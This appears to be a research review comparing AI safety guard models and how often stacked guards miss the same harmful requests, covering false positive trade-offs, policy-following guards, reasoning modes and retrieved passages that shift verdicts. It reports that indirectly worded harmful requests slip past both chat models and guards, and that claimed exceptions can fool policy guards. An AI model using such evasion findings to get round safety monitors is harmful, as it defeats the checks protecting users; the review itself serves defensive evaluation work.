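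A flag doesn't prove that a score is inflated either. NVIDIA's guard was trained on Aegis data but scored slightly lower on Aegis than three unflagged guards.

Contamination could make vendor diversity look better or worse than it is. If two guards have both trained on a test set, they will miss few of its items and rarely miss the same one, but they might fail together much more often on new requests. If only one has trained on the set, the other will seem to add almost nothing.

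Agreement between published tables can also mislead, because developers often copy scores their rivals published instead of running the guards again. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, takes its figures for WildGuard and ShieldGemma from the Qwen Team, a competitor, so matching scores in the two sources come from a single measurement.

### What two separate scores leave open

Suppose two guards each have 70% recall on the same 100 harmful requests, so each misses 30. If they miss the same 30, the joint miss rate is 30% and the second guard adds nothing. If no request is on both lists, the joint miss rate is 0%. Independent misses would give 9%. All three cases produce the same two benchmark scores. In general, two guards with miss rates p1 and p2 have a joint miss rate between these limits:

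lowest = the larger of 0 and p1 + p2 − 1

highest = the smaller of p1 and p2

MD-Judge missed 29% of the harmful prompts collected by Harsh and colleagues, and Granite Guardian missed 31%. The share that both missed could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 29%. Scores by category narrow this range a little. For profanity, MD-Judge missed 57% of the prompts and Granite Guardian missed 17%, so at most 17% got past both, and possibly none did.

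Separate scores are enough to show that two models missed some of the same prompts only when their miss rates add up to more than 100%. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the harmful prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%, so both must have missed at least 42% of them. For threats, the minimum is 68%. These minimums don't show that the models' misses are correlated, because independent misses would overlap more, at about 50% overall and 70% for threats.

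Counting the prompts that two guards both miss requires each guard's verdict on each prompt. Harsh and colleagues ran all 14 guards on the same prompts, so they could have counted these shared misses for all 91 pairs, but their paper reports only each guard's totals.

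## Experiments that count how often guards miss the same request

Karne (2026) ran Meta's Llama Guard 3, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on the same harmful requests. The paper, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, reports how many requests got past each guard and how many got past both guards in each pair. Karne also tested three monitors that read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

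Karne started with 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model write two more versions of each. Every request then had an indirect version that implies the aim, a plain one that states it, and a blunt one that spells it out with nothing softened. Two people independently checked a sample of 100 requests. One judged that all three versions were requests for the same thing in 97 cases, and the other in all 100.

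The main model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne collected eight replies to each version and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of those 344, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request, so the softer wording had rarely made the request harmless.

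A guard matters most for these 344 requests because Gemma doesn't refuse them, so the user gets an answer if the guard misses one. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests, WildGuard missed 177, Qwen3Guard missed 245 and Llama Guard 3 missed 321. The three activation monitors each missed between 259 and 270.

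### What a second guard added at equal false positive rates

Karne combined WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, flagging a message if either model did, and left both thresholds unchanged. The pair missed 108 requests, 45 fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but it also flagged 1.8% of the harmless messages. With its threshold lowered to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. At equal false positive rates, adding WildGuard therefore caught 8 more of the 344 requests.

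Karne also raised both guards' thresholds in each pair until the pair flagged at most 1% of harmless messages. The table covers the six pairs of text guards. The prediction is the number of requests that would get past both guards at these raised thresholds if their misses were independent. The last column gives φ at the original thresholds, calculated from the published counts.

| Pair | Missed by the better guard alone | Missed by the pair | Predicted if independent | φ |
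|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 163 | 149 | 0.34 |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 177 | 203 | 180 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 208 | 208 | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 216 | 216 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 177 | 219 | 210 | 0.23 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 245 | 299 | 288 | 0.29 |

Every pair missed more requests than its better member did alone. Four pairs also missed more than predicted for independent misses, and two matched that prediction. The excess is clearest for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, with a 95% interval of 185 to 222 misses. The best pair's interval, 145 to 180, includes both its predicted count and the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. With the activation monitors included, 15 of 21 pairs missed more than predicted, and no pair using the either-flags rule beat gpt-oss-safeguard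 alone. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests.

Overlapping misses are only a small part of the reason. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had failed independently, 149 requests would still have got past both, barely fewer than the 153 that got past gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The higher thresholds matter more. To keep the pair's false positive rate at 1%, each guard can flag only a little over half a percent of harmless messages. At half a percent, WildGuard alone misses 221 requests instead of 177, and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 238 instead of about 160.

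Karne gave both guards in a pair the same false positive rate, which puts pairs of unequal strength at a disadvantage. A deployer could instead give the stronger guard most of the allowed false positives and let the weaker one flag only the messages it scores highest. The best split can't do worse than the stronger guard alone, because the deployer could give that guard all of the allowed false positives. How much a well-chosen uneven split would gain is unknown.

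Averaging the two guards' rankings worked better for one pair. Karne ranked messages by each guard's score, averaged the two ranks and flagged the messages with the highest averages. At a 1% false positive rate, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 133 requests, 20 fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging can catch a request that both guards score as fairly suspicious, whereas the either-flags rule requires a very high score from one of them. No other averaged pair missed fewer requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and every pair that included Llama Guard 3 missed about 300.

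The results also depend on the harmless messages used to set the thresholds. With thresholds set on a different collection of chatbot conversations, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 270 of the 344 requests and WildGuard 258, which reversed their ranking. Allowing more false positives makes a larger difference. WildGuard alone let through only 39 requests when it could flag 10% of harmless messages. Karne tested pairs only at false positive rates between 1% and 2%, so a second guard might be more useful, or less useful, to a deployer who accepts more false positives.

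### Correlation and the guards' origins

The guards' published origins do not predict these φ values well. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have the highest correlation, although they have different base models and rely on different AI models for labels. Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard have almost no correlation, although they used much the same list of harms. Karne gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy modelled on Llama Guard's taxonomy. It passed 153 requests with that policy and 172 with one modelled on WildGuard's taxonomy.

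The low correlation between Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard is weak evidence of diversity, however. Llama Guard 3 passed 93% of the requests, so φ for this pair couldn't have exceeded 0.24 even with complete overlap. gpt-oss-safeguard also gave a different verdict on 17% to 25% of requests when Karne reran it, so the published figures use the majority verdict from three runs. These random changes are unrelated to other guards' errors, and they make gpt-oss-safeguard look more independent than it would if its verdicts were stable.

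### Why softly worded requests get past all four guards

Karne attributes this to guards treating explicit wording as evidence of harm. All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard, the least sensitive to wording, flagged 59% and 76%.

Gemma's refusals followed the same pattern, so its failures overlapped with the guards'. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests Gemma refused and only 4% of those Gemma answered. The rates for gpt-oss-safeguard were much closer, at 63% and 55%. The pattern also appeared when Karne replaced Gemma with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Qwen refused 470 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and each of the four guards passed between 195 and 422 of them.

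An experiment inside Qwen3Guard supports the explanation. Karne measured the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added that change to the activations for other indirect requests without altering their text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 26%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A change measured on rewritten harmless messages raised the share to 96%, so bluntness alone can produce most of the effect. The experiment covered only one guard, but similar internal measurements in Llama Guard 3 and Gemma rose with blunter wording.

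WildGuard missed 46% of the indirect requests, 12% of the plain ones and 1% of the blunt ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 60%, 11% and 1%. Wording is therefore a form of shared difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee showed is enough to make separately built programs fail together. If a deployer received equal numbers of each kind of request and the guards' misses were unrelated within each kind, both guards would miss the same 9.6% of requests. That is twice the 4.7% given by multiplying their overall miss rates, and φ would be 0.29. Most of the 344 requests in the pair tests got an answer only in their indirect version, so differences in wording contribute little to the φ values in the table. The guards' misses would probably be more correlated on traffic that mixes blunt and indirect requests.

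Retraining one guard helped much more than adding another. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings and tested it on the rest. Its recall on indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless messages in indirect wording, because it had seen such wording only in harmful examples. Adding harmless messages in all three wordings to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%. Of the harmful requests that Gemma failed to refuse, the share that also got past the guard fell from 78% to 6%. Pairing the original Qwen3Guard with gpt-oss-safeguard still let 60% through at the same 1% budget.

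The test requests came from the same rewriting process as the training examples, so the results probably overstate the retrained guard's performance. On 24 other test sets, its average recall rose less, from 44% to 55%. It also flagged 9% of harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining.

### Changing the vendor and changing the method

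Yang's experiment on actions proposed by AI agents can separate these two changes. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 were dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models judged every action. Another layer consisted of 174 fixed text patterns. The four judges were general chat models, not guard products, so the results apply to guards only indirectly.

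Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. They missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about 6 expected if their misses were independent. The fixed rules missed 75 actions, and Opus also missed 7 of those, compared with about 8 expected. A referral to a human reviewer counts as a catch in these figures. For part of the test, the service supplied a different version of Opus from the one Yang requested.

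With referrals counted as misses, the correlation between misses (φ) ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and from −0.03 to 0.05 for the rules paired with each judge. Two judges were therefore equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but there were too few joint misses to establish that they fail independently.

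Changing the vendor made much less difference. Two Claude judges together were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, while GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44. That small advantage may come from how Yang collected the GPT-5.5 verdicts, in larger batches and without recording the exact version. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek was tested on 431 of the dangerous actions, with better records. Its pairings with each of the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, and the pairing with GPT-5.5 scored lowest.

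The rules were useful because they caught actions that the judges missed. Yang formed all four possible panels of three judges and counted how many more actions each panel would catch with either the rules or the fourth judge added. Summed over the four panels, the rules caught 86 actions that the panel had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added nothing to any panel, because the judges already caught those additional actions. A vendor's new guard could likewise score much better on benchmarks but add nothing to a deployer's existing stack.

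The rules' advantage was smaller on 558 risky code snippets from another research team, where every layer missed more than half of the snippets. On a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, pairing the rules with one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairing two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The layer counts cover only misses, so they don't show how a pair would compare with a single judge at the same false positive rate.

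Using a different method doesn't always reduce overlap either. Unlike text guards, Karne's activation monitors use the main model's activations instead of the message alone, and they never produce a written verdict. Yet when WildGuard or Qwen3Guard is paired with one of these monitors, the published counts give a φ of 0.23 to 0.51, about the same as for many pairs of text guards. The monitors' measure of harm also rises with blunt wording, so they have the same weakness as the guards. Fixed rules for agent actions overlapped less with the judges, possibly because the rules don't depend on how a language model interprets the text.

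### Shared company, shared architecture and accuracy

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of models coming from the same company on a much larger scale, using general models that answered exam questions. One dataset, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

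The researchers then estimated which characteristics of a pair were associated with more agreement. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 7 points, and models with the same base architecture (the design of the underlying model) agreed about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for these factors. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, estimated agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm.

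If guards behave like the models in these exams, switching to another company would remove only a small part of the overlap, and two very accurate guards might share a larger proportion of their remaining errors than two mediocre ones. But the exam results are only indirect evidence about guards. Two guards that both miss a harmful request necessarily give the same wrong verdict, so what matters is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' main measure doesn't show this, because it includes only cases where both models are wrong. The comparison with random choice also assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible, so some of the excess agreement may come from the questions themselves.

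### Mixed panels compared with copies of one model

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed panels of three judge models with a panel of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each panel decided by majority vote whether a chat model's reply was harmful. The mixed panels were all 20 possible trios from six small chat models by different developers. Five chat models wrote replies to 5,000 prompts, and a much larger Qwen model supplied the reference labels. The table compares the median result for the mixed trios with the result for the three copies.

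| Model that wrote the replies | Recall, mixed | Recall, copies | False positive rate, mixed | False positive rate, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the mixed trios' better precision and lower false positive rates on the two GLM models, but recall was also lower there. On the two Qwen models, the mixed trios caught more harmful replies but also raised more than twice as many false alarms. They didn't do better on both measures for any of the five models, so the differences may only reflect how readily the judges in each panel call a reply harmful.

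Results also varied widely with the choice of judges. For Qwen3-14B's replies, the middle half of the mixed trios had false positive rates from 5.4% to 18.6%. The reference labels are also somewhat uncertain, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader tends to overrate less accurate models, especially ones from its own company. The Qwen grader may therefore have labeled some harmful replies from the smaller Qwen models as safe. If so, some of the panels' apparent false positives on those replies were correct.

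Under majority voting, unlike the either-flags rule, a panel of three passes a harmful reply if only one judge recognises it. A mixed panel therefore gains recall over three copies of one model only where at least two of its judges catch harmful replies that the copies miss. For example, all three copies of Llama passed a story that humiliated a boy with taunts about his sex, but a mixed panel caught it because its Qwen and Gemma judges outvoted its Llama judge.

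### Safeguards under separate attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and measured how strongly each pair's failures were correlated. Their baseline was the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, a φ of 0.62. No pair was clearly above it. Five of the 21 pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates used for the baseline differed by as much as 0.094. Only one of the seven safeguards was a guard model, so no pair consisted of guard models from different vendors.

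Among the pairs that left out the guard model, differences in how easily the attacker could reach each goal without a safeguard accounted for 71% of the association. This share fell to 34% when the researchers protected Llama 2, a chat model that refuses harmful requests more readily. It was 48% with a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. The share therefore depends on the main model and the attack, so a deployer can't apply a figure from one experiment to another stack.

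The experiment also shows that φ can be misleading when a safeguard catches nearly everything or nearly nothing. The six pairs that included the guard model had φ values between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values are weak evidence of diversity because the guard let so few attacks through that it had hardly any misses to share. At the other extreme, two filters had a φ of 1 on the same 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them, so the result in both cases was the chat model's own reply. A deployer should therefore check each safeguard's miss rate before interpreting the correlation.

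### Why a second guard helps less than multiplication predicts

To make Karne's and Yang's results easier to compare, the table shows the share of one system's misses that a second system catches. It uses their counts with both systems at their original settings, and again treats a referral to a human as a catch.

| First system | Added system | Misses by the first system | Share the added system caught | Share expected if independent |
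|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | WildGuard | 153 | 29% | 49% |
| WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | 177 | 6% | 29% |
| WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | 177 | 1% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | Claude Haiku | 59 | 51% | 89% |
| Claude Opus | Fixed rules | 59 | 88% | 87% |

The added system always caught some inputs the first had missed, because two systems rarely miss exactly the same ones. But in every pair of models, it caught far fewer than it would have if their errors were independent. Llama Guard 3 caught so few of these requests that even with independent errors it would have found only 7% of WildGuard's misses.

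The studies seem to disagree about correlation partly because they use different baselines. Karne and Yang compared joint misses with the product of the separate miss rates, and most pairs of models missed the same requests more often than that product predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used repeated attacks on an undefended model as their baseline, which already accounts for some goals being easier to achieve than others, and no pair stood out. Their pairs without the guard model would have looked strongly correlated against Karne and Yang's baseline.

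Both findings fit the idea that models often fail together because the same inputs are hard for all of them. It is uncertain how much of the overlap this explains, and Yang's estimates for AI judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how the analysis measures difficulty and counts referrals. Shared training data could explain part of the rest, but none of these experiments compared two guards that differed only in training data.

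False alarms further reduce the benefit of adding a second guard. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each flagged 1% of harmless messages, and together they flagged 1.8%, so few of their false alarms overlapped even though many of their misses did. Adding Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard helped even less. At the original thresholds, it caught 2 more of the 344 requests and raised the share of harmless messages flagged from 1% to 1.8%. Lowering WildGuard's own threshold until it flagged 2% of harmless messages caught 44 more requests.

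## Experiments comparing policy-following guards with fixed-category guards

Of the four guards Karne tested, only gpt-oss-safeguard follows a policy that the deployer writes. The other three guards' misses were generally more correlated with one another than with gpt-oss-safeguard's. A deployer might therefore gain more by pairing a policy-following guard with a fixed-category guard than by pairing two fixed-category guards from different vendors. The two kinds could still make the same mistakes, even though they classify content differently.

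### How each kind reaches a verdict

A policy-following guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard handles each message in four steps:

1. The application puts the deployer's policy into the guard's instructions. A typical policy defines its terms, lists what is forbidden and what is allowed, and gives a few labelled examples.
2. The application adds the message to be judged.
3. The guard generates written reasoning that compares the message with the policy.
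4. The guard generates a verdict, and the application extracts it from the text.

A fixed-category guard outputs a verdict directly from the message. Its prompt may name the harm categories, but it learned what counts as a violation from labelled examples in training.

Suppose a company runs an assistant for process servers, who deliver court papers. A user asks for the current home address of a man who has to receive a summons. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard would probably flag the request under its privacy category. The company could ignore all privacy flags, but then it would also ignore flags on requests from stalkers.

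With gpt-oss-safeguard, the company could start from the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its benchmark. That policy forbids exposing private personal information and lists a request for someone's home address as an example of a violation. The company could add an exception for serving court papers, and the guard should then pass the user's request. But the guard could then also miss a stalker who claims to be serving papers, because it can't check the claim.

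A stack that blocks a request when either guard flags it would probably catch the stalker, because the fixed-category guard doesn't apply the exception, but it would also block the genuine process server for the same reason. In such a stack, the fixed-category guard cancels any exception the deployer writes for the other guard.

Many policy-following guards also generate written reasoning, but a guard can have either feature without the other.

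| Guard | Source of the rules | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Deployer's policy | Yes, at low, medium or high effort |
| DynaGuard (research team) | Deployer's list of rules | Optional |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | Built-in or deployer's criteria | Optional |
| Shieldstral (Mistral AI) | Deployer's yes-or-no question | No |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B (NVIDIA) | Standard prompt with 22 categories | Optional |
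| GuardReasoner (research team) | Mostly training examples | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Mostly training examples | No |

According to Mistral AI, Shieldstral calculates the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the deployer's question and converts them into a score.

### Both kinds on the same test sets

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the US bank Capital One ran both kinds of guard on the same test sets in *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduced their own policy-following guard of the same name. The table shows F1 scores for the other vendors' guards on three of the sets, the average over all the tests, and the average time per item.

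| Guard | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | XSTest | All tests | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.0 | 58.2 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.2 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 44.1 | 39.0 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 1.3 |
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 83.3 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard, reasoning | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.6 | 83.9 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, low effort | 100.0 | 94.1 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 8.1 |
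| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium effort | 100.0 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, high effort | 96.0 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 63.0 |

The two kinds of guard differ most on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests covering an unusually wide range of harms. The three fixed-category guards scored between 39 and 59, and the two policy-following guards scored between 84 and 94. Part of this gap may exist because testers can describe the harms in a test to a policy-following guard but can't change what a fixed-category guard learned. WildGuard did best on XSTest.

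These scores suggest that the two kinds of guard have different strengths, but they don't show whether the guards miss different requests. The top-scoring model in this table, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, had only 25% recall in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, which used different policies and labels.

OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer with that much data on one harm may be better off training a classifier for it.

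### What happens when the policy changes

A guard that follows its policy should change its verdict when the relevant rule changes. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking items that broke a rule and deleting only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model without guard training, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning switched on.

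DynaGuard does use the policy to some extent. When the researchers deleted every rule, accuracy collapsed because the models called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard plausibly learned a general idea of harm in training and applies it whenever the prompt contains rules, even if none of them covers the item. If so, it works partly like a fixed-category guard and might also miss some of the content that such guards miss. The experiment shows only that DynaGuard tends to flag content the policy allows.

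Li and colleagues, who were introducing a competing guard, also shuffled the order of the rules. DynaGuard's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. GuardReasoner's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, but its verdicts stayed the same only 66% of the time. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on the same content under different policies, because a model given a new policy in its prompt may not apply it.

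Small differences in a rule's wording can legitimately change a verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper about an unrelated guard of the same name, gives the example of an AI agent that tries a forbidden operation and fails. The agent has violated a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. If a deployer writes only "must not delete customer records", the guard has to infer whether a failed attempt counts as a violation.

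Rewording a policy without changing its meaning can also change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), four small general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged records of AI agents' behaviour. They were not guard products but, like policy-following guards, they applied a written policy. The researchers moved the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the front, and three people checked that the meaning was unchanged. This changed between 2.7% and 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such effect.

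Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the small models' verdicts, nearly always from "unsafe" to "safe". The models therefore responded much more strongly to the policy's substance than to its layout.

Rewording changed the verdict on mostly different items for each model. For any two models, fewer than 20% of the items that flipped for at least one of them flipped for both. Weng and colleagues conclude that each model has its own sensitivities, which would favour combining vendors. But if two models each flipped on a random 10% of items, only about 5% of the items that flipped for at least one would flip for both, so an overlap of just under 20% could be well above chance.

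Identical runs also sometimes gave different verdicts. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of repeated verdicts disagreed, depending on the model. Karne found much more variation in gpt-oss-safeguard, which changed its verdict on about a fifth of softly worded requests. A deployer can reduce the variation by taking the majority verdict from several runs, but each run adds cost.

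Long policies also cause errors. Based on early testing, the web guide *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although it says the guard can handle about 10,000. It also advises against vague qualifiers such as "usually".

OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the 120B version got 46.3% of items right and the 20B version 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general gpt-oss models. This measure is strict, since a guard that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies, with unrelated errors, would score only 44%. Still, a deployer who combines many rules in one prompt should expect the guard to misapply some of them.

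### Switching reasoning on and off

Written reasoning usually makes a guard more accurate overall, but it can lower recall when the deployer tolerates few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's data, then compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 77% of unsafe items and flagged 15% of safe ones. When the researchers set the threshold to flag only 1% of safe items, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

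The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. They measured the model's estimated probability that an item was unsafe after each word of its reasoning. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%. If mistaken verdicts are as confident as correct ones, no threshold can remove the false alarms without losing many true detections.

This doesn't happen with every guard, or at least not as severely. At the same 1% false-positive limit in Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard missed fewer requests than any of the non-reasoning guards. But a reasoning guard's F1 score is a poor guide to how it will perform in a stack that tolerates few false positives.

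Reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured how often this happened while training two small models to decide when to reason. Towards the end of training, in the cases where one model reasoned, reasoning corrected 23% of its verdicts and turned another 17% from right to wrong. For the other model, the figures were 20% and 18%. Reasoning therefore changed whether the verdict was right in about two-fifths of these cases, but the net gain was small.

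So a single guard can make quite different mistakes with reasoning on and off. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each. A deployer could try this before paying for a second vendor, and should at least compare the two options when testing whether the second vendor is worth the cost.

gpt-oss-safeguard's average F1 fell from 90.5 at low reasoning effort to 82.0 at high effort, while the time per item rose from 8 seconds to 63. F1 may have fallen because the guard sometimes ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that the related general model gpt-oss-20B did so in about 20% of cases at high effort. When a guard gives no verdict, the application has to either block the message or pass it. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library blocks it, according to the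 documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, which can cause a false alarm.

Even at low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took about ten times as long as Llama Guard 3 on Capital One's hardware. If an application runs both at once and waits for both verdicts, the user waits for the slower one.

Decision models such as Jev, which return a score without generating text, are meant to avoid this delay. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) report that review time per AI agent task averaged 1.33 seconds with their guard of this type and 4.80 seconds with a judge that generates text. They observed no policy violations with either.

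In October 2026, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compared Jev models with guardrails from the software company Red Hat on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat published the comparison and has a commercial interest in the result. It develops and supports the NeMo Guardrails software with NVIDIA, according to Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026). In that software, a guardrail can be anything that gives a yes-or-no answer about a text, including a length check, so "traditional guardrails" is a broader group than fixed-category guards.

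Comparisons like this also depend on the threshold the tester sets for each model. Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that many people leave decision models at the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task, which can make a model look worse than it is.

### How other text in the message affects both kinds

A policy-following guard receives both the policy and the message as text, so it could mistake a sentence in the message for an instruction. Artificial Analysis's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard includes a rule never to follow instructions inside the message being judged. Fixed-category guards built on language models could make the same mistake. The risk is plausibly greater for a policy-following guard because it is trained to apply whatever rules it receives, but the experiments described here didn't measure that difference.

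Harmless text can also change a guard's verdict. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the user's question before the main model answers. To test how such passages affect guards, She et al. added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the guards' verdicts with and without the passages.

The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (not gpt-oss-safeguard). All five received essentially the same prompt with the same 16 harm categories, so the study compares trained guards with general models that apply a written list.

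On average, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on harmful requests. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The average miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. The two gpt-oss models changed their verdicts less often than any Llama Guard model and missed the fewest harmful requests.

On 1,569 harmless requests, the gpt-oss models had the highest false positive rates, and Llama Guard 4 had the fewest changed verdicts, the reverse of its result on harmful requests. The researchers interpret these results as complementary strengths, but the gpt-oss models may simply have been stricter, since a guard that flags more of everything will have fewer misses and more false alarms. The study didn't compare the guards at equal false positive rates or count the requests that two guards both missed.

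The harmless encyclopedia passages pushed both kinds of guard toward a "safe" verdict, apparently by making the whole message look safer. About two-thirds of the changed verdicts on harmless requests corrected a false alarm, while most of those on harmful requests created a miss. If the passages affect both guards in a stack this way, both will miss more harmful requests, though possibly not the same ones.

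The guards' stability ranking changed when they judged replies instead of requests. The passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on average, and gpt-oss-20B became the least stable of the five guards, with about 15% of its verdicts changed. The order of the three Llama Guards also changed, and Llama Guard 4 became the most stable of them. A pair of guards that works well on requests therefore needs a separate test on replies.

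Simple remedies helped little. High reasoning effort lowered gpt-oss-120B's rate of changed verdicts by about half a percentage point on requests and 1.5 points on replies. A prompt telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced changed verdicts on requests for three of the five guards, but for four of the five it increased the share of changes that were for the worse. Sending the guard the user's question without the passages is probably safer where possible.

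### Why the two kinds may still fail alike

A policy-following guard and a fixed-category guard can share a base model, as DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard do. If the base model doesn't recognise a threat, a better policy may not help, although this is an inference from how the guards were built. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard had very different results on StrongREJECT, which shows that guards with the same base model don't always miss the same threats.

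A deployer can also give two guards the same policy. Artificial Analysis wrote its own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, adapting each to the guard's format. All three policies cover violence, weapons, crime and hate, but none mentions election misinformation or copyright infringement, so a deployer who used them would have guards from three vendors and no rule against either harm. The policies do differ in places, since only the Granite Guardian policy mentions attempts to trick the main model into dropping its rules.

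The deployer can easily fix this problem by reading the policies and adding what is missing. Giving two guards differently worded policies might also make their mistakes less similar, since small changes in wording affect different models on different items. But differently worded policies can differ in what they allow, and under the either-flags rule the stricter one applies.

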